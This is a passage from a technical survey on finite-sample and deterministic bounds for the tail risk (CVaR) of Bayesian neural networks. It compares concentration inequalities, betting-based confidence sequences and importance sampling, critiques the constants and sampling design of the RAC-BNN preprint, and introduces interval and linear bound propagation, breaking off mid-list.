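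Mhammedi and colleagues replace the range under the square root with the CVaR itself. They multiply each loss by the weight that the dual form of CVaR assigns to it, which is at most 1/α. The products have an ordinary mean equal to the CVaR, so standard inequalities for means apply. Writing C for the true and Ĉ for the empirical CVaR, their Theorem 11 for losses in [0, 1] states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

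C − Ĉ ≤ max{√(12 C ln(1/δ)/(5αN)), 3 ln(1/δ)/(αN)} + C · {√(ln(1/δ)/(2αN)) + ln(1/δ)/(3αN)}

Because C appears on both sides, one solves numerically for the largest C that satisfies the inequality. The method helps when the tail loss is small. If the empirical CVaR is 0.1, then at N = 10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05 the bound is 0.164, which is 0.064 above the empirical value. For wx, whose CVaR is near the ceiling, the bound is 0.993.

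The constants need checking before anyone relies on them, because one step of the proof applies Bennett's inequality, a standard bound for means, with a leading term half its usual size. With the usual term, the bound of 0.164 becomes 0.178, and the bound for wx exceeds 1.

### Choosing the threshold on a separate sample

A simpler approach, which gives tighter results, is to choose a threshold t first and then bound the mean of the excess Y = max(Z − t, 0). This works because any t yields a valid upper bound on CVaR.

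A pilot sample supplies t, normally its VaR. One then fixes t, discards the pilot and draws N fresh pairs. The excess lies between 0 and R = M − t. Bennett's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true mean of Y exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + R ln(2/δ)/(3N)

where V is the variance of Y. The variance is unknown, but with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the true standard deviation exceeds the sample's by at most R√(2 ln(2/δ)/(N − 1)). Substituting this and collecting terms gives the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil (2009), and with it the bound

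CVaR ≤ t + {mean of Y + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/N) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))}/α

with the mean and the variance V̂ taken from the fresh sample. Basu states a slightly looser version, with ln(3/δ) in place of ln(2/δ) and 3/N in place of 7/(3(N − 1)).

If t is close to the VaR, the excess is positive for only about a fraction α of the draws. For losses in [0, 1] and α = 0.05, the variance of the excess is then at most about 0.05. A variance of 0.05 gives a margin of 0.139 at N = 10,000 (0.153 in Basu's version). Most losses give a smaller margin. For wx with t = 0.7, the excess has variance 0.0007 and never exceeds 0.3, so the margin is 0.0195 and the bound is about 0.82.

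A pilot of 1,000 draws is enough here because it normally places t within 0.04 of the true VaR, and an error of that size raises the bound by at most about 0.011. The method also achieves the better dependence on α without Brown's continuity condition. The variance of Y is at most R times its mean, and at the VaR that mean equals α(CVaR − t), so after division by α the leading term is proportional to 1/√(αN).

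In the table, α = δ = 0.05. The bounds on wx use the exact distribution instead of a random sample, so bounds from actual runs scatter around them.

| Method | Conditions on the loss | Margin for losses in [0, 1], N = 10,000 | Bound on wx, N = 10,000 | Bound on wx, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW with full range | limits on both sides | 0.245 | none | 0.875 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | ceiling | at most 0.245 | 0.866 | 0.820 |
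| Brown | limits on both sides, continuous | 0.202 | none | 0.862 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues, constants as published | limits on both sides | 0.064 if the empirical CVaR is 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.853 |
| Two-sample | ceiling | 0.139 if the variance is 0.05 | 0.817 | 0.803 |

RAC-BNN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes its margin from the Wasserstein distance instead.

### Why every sample needs its own input and weights

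All these inequalities assume independent losses. Running every combination of 100 inputs and 100 weight vectors gives 10,000 losses, but they are not independent because each input appears in 100 pairs, so the inequalities do not apply with N = 10,000. If the 100 inputs happen to be easy ones, all 10,000 losses are too low. In the extreme case where the loss depends only on the input, there are only 100 distinct values, and the worst 5% of the losses come from just five inputs.

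For wx, the average excess over 0.7 on such a grid is only about as accurate as an average over 305 independent pairs. Its standard deviation is 0.0015, whereas the two-sample margin for N = 10,000 allows an error of only about 0.001 in the mean excess. By a normal approximation, a bound that should fail at most 5% of the time would fail roughly a quarter of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality for bounded means still holds for the grid average with N = 100, because the grid splits into 100 diagonals of 100 independent pairs each. But both designs take 10,000 runs of the network. The grid therefore only makes sense if posterior draws take a lot of computation, and draws from a Gaussian variational posterior take almost none.

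Draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and other Markov chain methods take a lot of computation, and each draw depends on the one before. If the correlation between losses k steps apart is 0.9^k, the variance of their mean is 19 times what it would be with independent draws, so 10,000 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones. A chain that stays around one peak of the posterior can be even worse, because its output may not show that it has missed other peaks.

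Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, face the same problem when they certify controllers for systems known only through data. They simulate each future with one posterior draw and fresh noise. To make the posterior draws independent, they either keep only every d-th state of a chain, with d large enough that the remaining correlation is negligible, or run a separate chain for each draw. Separate chains are independent by construction, but each needs its own burn-in, an initial stretch that is discarded because it still depends on the starting point. No theorem gives how long the burn-in must be, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about the sampler.

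An analyst who has only a stored list of networks from a chain can still get an exact guarantee, but it covers the list rather than the posterior. If the analyst picks a network from the list at random, with replacement, for each new input, the losses are independent and the bound holds for the joint CVaR over the inputs and the list.

### Tuning, retrying and stopping early

An analyst can't certify a network's tail risk with a sample that influenced the choice of network, loss or threshold. If the analyst certifies twenty candidate networks with separate samples, each at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach 64%. Picking the network with the lowest bound then makes a false bound more likely to be selected. Reusing one sample for all twenty doesn't remove this selection effect.

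In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the corresponding rule to AI agents that do office work under human review. They use development cases to choose a policy for which of an agent's results a human should check, then freeze the policy and test it on cases they didn't use to choose it.

Repeated attempts require a further correction. Lefringhausen and colleagues adjust a controller until it passes, drawing a fresh validation set for each attempt and dividing the failure probability δ equally among a maximum number of attempts. The correction is modest because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm. With ten attempts at δ = 0.005 each, the DKW margin is 33% wider than with a single attempt at δ = 0.05.

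A margin calculated for a fixed N no longer applies if we check the bound repeatedly as the sample grows and stop once it looks good enough. A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving a bound after each draw, with all the bounds correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. We can therefore stop after any number of draws, as *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) notes for its certificates.

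Recent work builds such sequences from bets. Fix t on a pilot sample and rescale the excess to Y = max(Z − t, 0)/(M − t), which lies in [0, 1]. For each candidate value m of its mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is below m. Each draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(m − Y)

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m). The gambler must choose it before seeing that draw, a condition that *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) also imposes. If the true mean is m or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. One therefore rejects every m at which the wealth has reached 1/δ. The largest m that remains is an upper bound on the mean of Y. Multiplying it by (M − t)/α and adding t gives an upper bound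 on CVaR that stays valid whenever one stops.

In the extreme case where no loss in 10,000 draws exceeds t, a gambler who always stakes the maximum has wealth (1 − m)^(−10,000), which passes 20 once m exceeds 0.0003. At α = 0.05 the bound on CVaR is then t + 0.006(M − t), compared with t + 0.017(M − t) from the empirical Bernstein inequality. But a single loss at the ceiling would reduce this gambler's wealth to zero, so practical schemes use smaller stakes and adjust them to the variance seen so far.

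Basu compared nine kinds of bound on the error rate of classifiers that sort users' requests to digital assistants. Betting gave the tightest bounds on all four datasets among the methods that used no data from another dataset. Basu's proof that the betting bound is valid assumes non-negative stakes, but the formula needs negative stakes to give an upper bound, so it is better to take the construction from the older literature on betting.

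These betting papers bound means, and fixing the threshold turns their results into bounds on CVaR. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) cites betting tests by Wang and colleagues (2024) that check VaR or expected shortfall forecasts already in use against actual losses.

### Losses without a ceiling

If a loss has no maximum value, as with regression error, bounding it from samples requires an assumption about its tail. A common assumption is that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails decay at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ.

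The bound in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) also uses this assumption, but it does not help here because it limits the probability that the estimate is too high, and a certificate has to limit the probability that it is too low. Its constants also depend on the density of the loss near the VaR, which is unknown.

The result of Mhammedi and colleagues does have the right direction. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true CVaR exceeds the empirical one by at most

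(σ/α)√(2 ln(2/δ)/N) + |z − E[Z]| · {√(ln(1/δ)/(2αN)) + ln(1/δ)/(3αN)}

where z is the sampled loss at the edge of the tail. The paper prints ln(1/δ) in the first term, but the theorem it comes from requires ln(2/δ). The proof also drops a factor of 2 that its own moment bound attaches to every sample, so the rate is more trustworthy than the constants. For a standard Gaussian loss, whose 5% CVaR is 2.06, the formula gives a margin of about 0.70 at N = 10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05.

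Clipping gives a tighter bound under the same assumption. Because Z equals min(Z, B) + max(Z − B, 0), the CVaR of Z is at most the CVaR of the clipped loss min(Z, B) plus E[max(Z − B, 0)]/α. For a sub-Gaussian loss with mean zero and σ = 1, clipping at B = 5 makes the second term less than 0.00002. The two-sample method applied to the clipped loss then has a margin of about 0.125. This comparison comes from a direct calculation, not a published result.

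Heavier tails require a higher clipping level. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also uses truncation and assumes only that some moment of the loss, of order slightly above one, is bounded. Suppose we know only that E[Z²] ≤ 1. Since max(Z − B, 0) never exceeds Z²/(4B), clipping at B = 50 limits the correction at α = 0.05 to at most 0.1. But the range is then about 50, so the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone adds about 0.86 at N = 10,000.

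In every case, σ or the moment limit has to come from outside the sample, because a sample with no catastrophic loss is consistent with a small σ even if the true σ is large.

### Rare tails

When α is very small, or when the worst losses come from a tiny part of the input and weight space, plain sampling draws almost only harmless pairs. Importance sampling draws from a density g that makes harmful pairs more likely, and multiplies each excess by p/g, where p is the intended density. The mean of the weighted excess is still the expected excess under p, so the two-sample method still works if the weighted excess has a known upper limit.

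For wx, one can draw w and x from the density 6u⁵ on [0, 1], which makes values near 1 more likely. Each draw then has weight 1/(36(wx)⁵). This weight grows without limit as wx approaches 0, but the excess over 0.7 is zero there, so the weighted excess never exceeds 0.0095. The variance of the weighted excess is about 40 times smaller than before. With 10,000 draws, the bound falls from 0.817 to 0.800, and the exact value is 0.798.

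The same idea is risky in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs are 784-pixel images with Gaussian noise on each pixel, and g widens the noise by 10%. The weight at the centre is then 1.1^784, or about 10³². If an inequality uses only the range of the weighted values, its margin is multiplied by the largest possible weight. Betting bounds adapt to the variance of these values, so the largest weight no longer acts as a fixed multiplier, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out. They still require the weighted values to have an upper limit. For non-negative variables without one, *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives lower bounds and calls upper bounds "nontrivial".

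A simple safeguard is to draw from p half of the time and from g the other half. The mixture density is then at least p/2, so no weight exceeds 2. The method also requires evaluating both densities exactly. This is possible for a Gaussian variational posterior, but for the true posterior p is known only up to a constant, and estimating that constant from the same draws loses the finite-sample guarantee. With the true posterior, one can still apply importance sampling to the inputs alone.

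Multilevel splitting reaches rarer events in small steps. It starts with, say, 1,000 draws and finds the loss level that the worst tenth exceed. It then copies those draws until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy by random steps that keep it above that level and preserve the distribution there. The method repeats this with higher and higher levels. After nine rounds, the region above the latest level has a probability of about one in a billion, estimated as the product of nine fractions, each about a tenth. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) uses this method to estimate how often a random input makes a network violate a required property.

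In splitting, the moved copies are dependent and the levels come from the same draws, so the inequalities for independent samples do not apply. Fixing the levels in advance makes the estimate correct on average, but it can still be too low in most runs and far too high in a few. Independent repetitions of the whole procedure would give a valid bound, but each would count as only one sample. Splitting is therefore more useful as a pilot run to find the dangerous region and suggest t and g. Fresh importance samples can then provide the certificate.

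### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap draws N losses with replacement from the sample, computes their CVaR, repeats this many times and takes a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, as the bound. For wx with 10,000 samples, the closely related normal approximation gives about 0.806, lower than the two-sample bound of 0.817. Both approximations improve as N grows, but neither is guaranteed to hold at any particular N.

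The bootstrap upper bound can be too low when large losses are rare. If the loss is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.02. With probability 0.37, a sample of 1,000 losses contains only zeros. Every resample then also contains only zeros, and the upper bound is 0. A nominal 95% bound is therefore wrong at least 37% of the time, because the bootstrap cannot produce a loss larger than those in the sample. The bounds based on a ceiling M account for larger losses absent from the sample.

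### The PAC-Bayes bound answers a different question

So far, the posterior and input distribution have been fixed, and the analyst could draw as many samples as the computing budget allowed. PAC-Bayes theory instead starts from n real data points drawn from an unknown distribution. It bounds the loss on new data from that distribution, even if training used the same n points to choose the posterior.

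The main theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues does this for CVaR. For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the posterior average of each network's CVaR is at most

Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 2ε′Ĉ + 27K/(5αn)

Here Ĉ is the empirical CVaR of the data points' losses, each averaged over the posterior, and ε′ = √(ln(J/δ)/(2αn)) + ln(J/δ)/(3αn), with J = log₂(n/α) rounded up. K is the sum of ln(J/δ) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from a prior fixed before seeing the data. The divergence is included because the posterior may depend on the data. The doubtful step in Theorem 11 also affects ε′.

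For a large network, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. With n = 50,000 and α = 0.05, the last term alone exceeds 1 once the divergence K passes 463. A network with a million weights exceeds that threshold if each weight contributes an average of 0.0005 to K. With K = 50 and Ĉ = 0.1, the bound at a total failure probability of 0.05 is about 0.34.

Even a small value would not certify the joint tail, because the posterior average can lie below the joint CVaR.

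A more direct approach uses labelled data held out from training. Pairing each of the n held-out examples with its own fresh posterior draw gives n independent losses under the real data distribution. The two-sample method then bounds the joint CVaR using the N examples left after the pilot, without a divergence term.

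## RAC-BNN, the published sampling method, and what its results show

RAC-BNN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, samples network outputs and fits a polytope, a region with flat faces, around them to show where they fall. It also uses the samples to compute the empirical CVaR of a loss, and adds a margin for sampling error. The published proof of that margin fails for a scalar loss, the only kind used in their experiments. A simpler inequality supports the same margins, but only if the sampled pairs of input and weights were independent, and the preprint does not make clear whether they were.

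### A polytope around the sampled outputs

To build the polytope, one fixes L directions in the space of outputs. For each direction, one finds the sampled output that lies furthest along it and places a face there. The polytope contains every sampled output by construction, but a new output can still fall outside. Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues limits how often this happens. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, a new output falls outside with probability at most ε, provided that

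N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + n + L)

where n is the number of outputs and e ≈ 2.718. The result comes from scenario optimisation, which studies what one can guarantee after enforcing a constraint only on sampled cases.

For a single face, more than ε of the probability can lie beyond it only if all N samples fell in the remaining part, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = δ = 0.05, 59 samples are enough to keep this chance below δ. Each extra face is another place where the polytope can be too small, so the required number of samples grows with the number of faces, L.

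The example in the preprint plots the probability of the true digit against that of the most likely wrong digit, so n = 2. With L = 16 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bracket is 3.00 + 2 + 16 = 21.00. Multiplying by 1.582 and dividing by 0.05 gives 664.3, which rounds up to 665 samples. Fewer would suffice, because at most 16 samples determine the polytope's position, and the exact binomial form of the scenario theorem then requires only about 460.

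The preprint describes the polytope as a "sound" approximation of the output set. In verification, "sound" normally means that the approximation contains every possible output, but this polytope may miss one output in twenty. In the abstract of the version accepted by the software engineering symposium SETTA 2025, Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to "probabilistically sound", which matches what Proposition 2 proves.

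### What the polytope implies for CVaR

Zhang and colleagues use the polytope as a picture and don't derive a CVaR bound from it, but one follows in a line. Let u be the largest loss at any point of the polytope, and M the ceiling on the loss. The loss exceeds u with probability at most ε, so its expected excess over u is at most ε(M − u). Setting t = u in the minimisation formula gives

CVaR ≤ u + ε(M − u)/α = (εM + (α − ε)u)/α for ε ≤ α

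If ε is larger than α, the whole tail may lie outside the polytope, and the only bound left is M.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.25, the bound is 0.2M + 0.8u. For the classification margin M is 1, so the bound on CVaR is negative only if every point in the polytope has a margin below −0.25. This is stricter than requiring the polytope to lie on the correct side of the line where the two class probabilities are equal. At α = 0.1 every margin would have to be below −1, which is impossible, and at α = 0.05 the bound equals the ceiling M, so the 665 samples add no information. Reducing ε to 0.001 would make the bound at α = 0.05 equal to 0.02M + 0.98u, but would require 33,215 samples.

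Drawing more samples can make this bound worse. For y = wx with α = δ = 0.05, the largest of 665 sampled losses is typically about 0.95, and the bound is about 0.96. With 10,000 samples, ε falls to 0.0003, but the largest loss rises to about 0.99, so the bound rises too. One can instead fix a lower u and count how often the loss exceeds it. Even with unlimited samples, the best choice, u ≈ 0.825, gives a bound of 0.882. The two-sample method of the previous section reaches 0.817 with 10,000 samples because it averages the actual excesses, while the coverage formula treats every loss above u as M.

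### The Wasserstein margin

For the CVaR itself, Zhang and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance W1 between the sampled and the true output distribution, then multiply by L₀/α, where L₀ limits how fast the loss changes with the output. Proposition 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and true CVaR differ by at most

(L₀ρ/α) · {C* · N^(−1/n) + √n · √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)}

Here ρ is the diameter of the set of possible outputs, and

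C* = √n · 2^((n−2)/2) · {1/(1 − 2^(1−n/2)) + 2}

The factor N^(−1/n) shrinks slowly when there are many outputs. For a vector of ten class probabilities, a margin of 0.1 at α = 1 would require more than 10³³ samples. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing the loss first and applying the proposition to that single number, so n = 1, L₀ = 1 and ρ is the range of the loss.

But the constant is not valid in one or two dimensions. At n = 1 the formula gives C* = −0.293, a negative contribution to an error bound, and at n = 2 it divides by zero. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) derives the constant by adding a bound on the expected Wasserstein distance to a bound on the fluctuation around it. The paper gives the constant only for distances of order p below half the dimension, so W1, where p = 1, requires at least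 three dimensions.

Boskos and colleagues mention that one can treat a lower-dimensional distribution as part of a higher-dimensional space, though the result is looser. Placing the margin loss in three dimensions makes the result much looser, raising the number of samples needed for a permitted error of H = 0.1 in either direction to about 20 million at α = 1 and 1.2 billion at α = 0.25.

The sample sizes in the preprint are far smaller, and they don't follow from the printed constant either. For MNIST with H = 0.1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, that constant gives 2,385 samples, but the table lists 2,520. Reversing the sign of the negative fraction inside C* changes the constant to 3.12, and Proposition 5 then gives the listed sizes for both α = 1 (2,520) and α = 0.25 (38,844). The preprint's code probably used this version of the constant.

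Reversing the sign does not repair the proof, because the first term of the formula shrinks as 1/N, while the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution generally shrinks as 1/√N in one dimension. For example, if the loss is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected distance at N = 2,520 is about 0.016, more than six times the first term, which is 0.0025.

A separate slip affects the formula for the required number of samples:

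N = (L₀ρ(C* + √n · √(2 ln(1/δ)))/(αH))^n

This formula relies on N^(−1/2) being no larger than N^(−1/n), which is true only for n ≥ 2. For a scalar loss (n = 1), it makes N proportional to 1/H and gives only 44 samples in the MNIST case above. The accompanying text also describes N as inversely proportional to H and α, but in the table, halving either one correctly multiplies N by nearly four.

### The reported margins survive under a simpler inequality

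The DKW inequality supports the reported margins without the doubtful constant. For a scalar loss, W1 is at most the range times the largest gap between the two distribution functions. The two-sided form of DKW limits that gap to √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in CVaR, in either direction, is therefore at most

(range/α) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

The classification margin has a range of 2. With δ = 0.05, this requires fewer than a third of the samples in the preprint:

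| Tail fraction α | Permitted error H | Samples listed for MNIST | Samples by two-sided DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2,520 | 738 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9,835 | 2,952 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 38,844 | 11,805 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 154,379 | 47,218 |

With the listed 2,520 or 38,844 independent samples, the error would be at most about 0.055, so Zhang and colleagues could have claimed a margin smaller than ±0.1.

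The largest entry in Zhang and colleagues' table is 1,706,025 samples, for the regression task Kin8nm with α = 0.25, H = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. They assume that the outputs are bounded and add that one can map them into a bounded set if necessary. The Kin8nm entries correspond to a range of about 5.38, which they don't derive. If the true range is larger, the margins for Kin8nm are too small under either inequality.

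On wx, Proposition 5 gives a much weaker bound than the methods of the previous section. With the reversed sign, α = δ = 0.05 and 10,000 samples, the margin is about 0.50, so the bound exceeds the ceiling of 1. With 100,000 samples the bound is 0.953, while those methods all give 0.875 or less.

### The experiments

The experiments cover three regression and two classification tasks. In the first regression task, a BNN learns a sine curve from noisy data, and Zhang and colleagues disturb the input π/2, where the curve reaches 1. The second is a version of the same task with two inputs. The third uses Kin8nm, a dataset on the dynamics of an eight-link robot arm, with eight input features. The classification tasks use images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

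The loss is 1 − y for the sine tasks, the absolute error for Kin8nm, and the margin between −1 and 1 for the images. The sine loss penalizes only predictions that are too low. A network that predicts 1.5 instead of 1 gets a loss of −0.5, which is better than the loss of 0 for a perfect prediction.

The table gives the empirical CVaRs, each with a margin of ±0.1. The regression values are those for δ = 0.05.

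| Task | Disturbance | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine, one input | noise up to 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| Noisy sine, two inputs | noise up to 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.173 | 0.268 |
| Kin8nm | noise up to 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| MNIST | L-infinity noise up to 0.1 | −0.999 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| MNIST | rotation up to 45° | −0.998 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| MNIST | contrast, factor 0.5 | −0.997 | −0.993 | −0.986 |
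| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity noise up to 0.1 | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Fashion-MNIST | rotation up to 15° | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Fashion-MNIST | contrast, factor 0.9 | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

L-infinity noise up to 0.1 means that no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

The Fashion-MNIST results show most clearly why the tail matters. Under pixel noise, the mean margin is −0.191, which suggests correct classification on average, but the worst quarter of outcomes has an average margin of 0.885. Because no margin can exceed 1, at least 22% of the sampled outcomes must be misclassifications. If the three columns describe the same distribution, the next quarter averages about 0 and the better half about −0.83. The network was highly confident in most draws and wrong in a large minority of them. The error margin of ±0.1 is too small to change this finding.

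On MNIST the ±0.1 matters more. For the worst quarter under pixel noise, the sample estimate is −0.999, but the certified upper bound is −0.899. Since a margin cannot fall below −1, the certified bound implies that the probability of misclassification is at most about 2.5%. The sample estimate suggests a probability below 0.05%, but the certified bound is too loose to establish that.

The MNIST results for rotation also seem inconsistent with the plots in the same preprint. The bump of confident mistakes under rotation lies above 0.25, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from the polytope of 665 samples that the network is vulnerable to rotation. But if the worst quarter of sampled margins averages −0.997, at most 0.07% of all sampled margins can exceed 0.25, which is less than one expected point among 665. The plots and the table presumably describe different images, networks or rotation ranges,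 but the preprint doesn't explain the difference or specify how many test images each table entry covers.

Zhang and colleagues call pixel noise, rotation and contrast "attacks", but they sample these disturbances at random. An attacker would search for the most harmful disturbance within the limit, which in high dimensions can do far more harm than a random one. For example, if a score is the sum of 784 pixels with equal weights, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction moves the score 48 times as far as one standard deviation of uniform random noise within the same limit. A CVaR of −0.999 under sampled noise therefore does not rule out a small, deliberately chosen disturbance that makes the network's prediction wrong. Methods such as *BNN-DP*, by Adams, Patanè and colleagues, address that risk by bounding the predictions for every input in a set.

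Zhang and colleagues relate their work to decision robustness, which concerns averaged predictions, but they compute a loss for each sampled network. The table therefore reports the joint CVaR, though in a mild form, since the smallest tail fraction is a quarter. At α = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 on the images would require about 961,000 samples with their formula, about 295,000 with two-sided DKW, and about 65,000 after the pilot with the two-sample method. The last figure holds even for a loss distribution poorly suited to that method. All three sample sizes are feasible for small networks, which run quickly.

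### Whether the pairs were independent

DKW can justify the reported margins only if the N losses are independent. Zhang and colleagues describe collecting a group of inputs x_i and a group of weight vectors w_j, then computing y_ij = f(x_i, w_j). The double index suggests that they ran every weight vector on every input, which would make the losses dependent. They then renumber the outputs with a single index. The proof of Proposition 2 relies on these outputs being independent and identically distributed, but the description of the sampling doesn't establish that they are.

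The regression results contain some indirect evidence that the experiments reused a small number of weight vectors. For Kin8nm, the average over the worst quarter is 0.097 in the column for δ = 0.05 and 0.103 in the column for δ = 0.01. Changing δ affects only the number of samples, so both columns estimate the same quantity. The listed sample sizes are 278,354 and 427,177. If the authors drew that many independent samples, the two averages would normally agree to within about 0.001, unless a few enormous errors dominate the tail. In the sine task with two inputs, the averages over the worse half differ even more, at 0.173 and 0.203. Reusing weight vectors would explain such gaps, but so would a retrained network or a different test point.

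The margins could be much wider. If the roughly 2,500 losses for α = 1 came from pairing 50 inputs with 50 weight vectors, and the loss depended mainly on the weights, there would be only about 50 independent values and the DKW margin would be about ±0.38 instead of ±0.1. For α = 0.25, a 197 by 197 grid gives roughly the listed 38,844 losses, and the margin under the same assumption would be about ±0.77. The Fashion-MNIST average of 0.885 would still be positive after subtracting 0.77, but the MNIST certificate would rise from about −0.9 to about −0.2.

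## Bounding the tail with boxes of weights and inputs

Deterministic certificates bound the loss over whole boxes of weights and inputs, so they don't depend on whether any samples were independent. For y = wx, a grid of 100 boxes is enough to prove that the 5% CVaR lies between 0.704 and 0.882. For networks with thousands of random weights, the method works only if the posterior is very narrow. With a wider posterior, boxes that hold enough probability contain networks that behave too differently from each other.

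### Interval bound propagation

Suppose that each input and each weight lies in its own interval. A layer computes weighted sums ζ = Σ Wz + b from the outputs z of the previous layer and then applies an activation function to each sum. Interval bound propagation carries guaranteed lower and upper bounds through these operations with three rules:

1. A product Wz is linear in W for fixed z and linear in z for fixed W, so its extremes lie at the corners of the two intervals. One computes the four products of endpoints and takes the smallest and the largest.
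2. For the weighted sum, one adds up the lower bounds of the products and the bias, and separately the upper bounds.
3. An increasing activation, such as ReLU(ζ) = max(ζ, 0), maps the endpoints of its input interval to the endpoints of its output interval.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the rules at work. Let

y = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

with x in [1, 2], w₁ in [−0.5, 1], w₂ in [0.5, 1], v₁ in [1, 1.5] and v₂ in [−1, −0.5]. The numbers are invented, and h₁ and h₂ stand for the outputs of the hidden neurons.

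| Quantity | Products at the four corners | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| w₁x | −0.5, −1, 1, 2 | [−1, 2] |
| h₁ = ReLU(w₁x) | | [0, 2] |
| w₂x | 0.5, 1, 1, 2 | [0.5, 2] |
| h₂ = ReLU(w₂x) | | [0.5, 2] |
| v₁h₁ | 0, 2, 0, 3 | [0, 3] |
| v₂h₂ | −0.5, −2, −0.25, −1 | [−2, −0.25] |
| y | | [−2, 2.75] |

The network can reach the lower bound of −2 but not the upper bound of 2.75, which would need x = 2 in the first neuron and x = 1 in the second. With the same x in both, the output is at most 1.5x − 0.25x = 1.25x, which has a maximum of 2.5 at x = 2. Interval propagation treats the two neurons as having separate inputs, and in a deep network the resulting slack accumulates from layer to layer.

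In classification, the last step turns intervals for the class scores into a bound on the loss. The true class has its lowest probability when its own score is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds. If there are two classes, with the true class's score in [2, 3] and the other's in [0, 1], the true class has probability at least e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73 everywhere in the box, so the margin is at most about −0.46.

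### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation replaces each neuron's interval with two linear functions of the inputs and weights, one below the neuron's value and one above it. Because x remains a variable in these functions, its contributions through different neurons can cancel.

In a network with fixed weights, a weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so only the activations introduce error. In a BNN, both factors of Wz vary, and z depends on x and on all earlier weights. The output is then a polynomial in the weights, even where every ReLU is active. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that such products also rule out mixed-integer linear programming, the standard tool for exactly verifying networks with fixed weights.

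McCormick's inequalities supply linear bounds for the product. If W is at most W^U and z is at least z^L, then (W^U − W)(z − z^L) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

Wz ≤ W^U z + z^L W − W^U z^L

A similar argument gives a lower bound. The error of the upper bound at any point is (W^U − W)(z − z^L), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. For wx on the unit square, the upper bound becomes wx ≤ x, which is exact at w = 1 but too high by 1 at w = 0 and x = 1.

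For the two-neuron network, the inequality gives w₁x ≤ x + w₁ − 1. On [−1, 2] the ReLU lies below the line (2/3)(ζ + 1), so h₁ ≤ (2/3)(x + w₁) and v₁h₁ ≤ x + w₁. The same steps for the second neuron give v₂h₂ ≤ −0.25x − 0.5w₂ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5. The sum is

y ≤ 0.75x + w₁ − 0.5w₂ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5

and its largest value over the box is 2.5, the true maximum. Such an exact result is luck, but linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals. They also take longer to compute, with a running time that grows as the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

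### Probabilistic and decision robustness

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied both kinds of propagation to BNNs. They bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe at every input in the region T:

P_safe = P(f(x, w) lies in S for every x in T)

Here S is a set of safe outputs, for example all score vectors in which the true class scores highest. Wicker and colleagues call P_safe probabilistic robustness in their 2023 preprint. It can be much smaller than the share of networks that are safe at any single input. If half of the networks fail only at x₁ and the other half only at x₂, half are safe at each of these inputs, but P_safe is zero.

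Decision robustness requires the BNN's final decision to be safe at every input in T. In regression with squared error, the decision is the posterior average of the outputs, and in classification it is the class with the highest average probability. As in an earlier example, two networks can both misclassify an input that their average classifies correctly, so a BNN can have decision robustness even if its P_safe is zero.

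Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had estimated probabilistic robustness from samples, with a failure probability. The box method gives a deterministic lower bound:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
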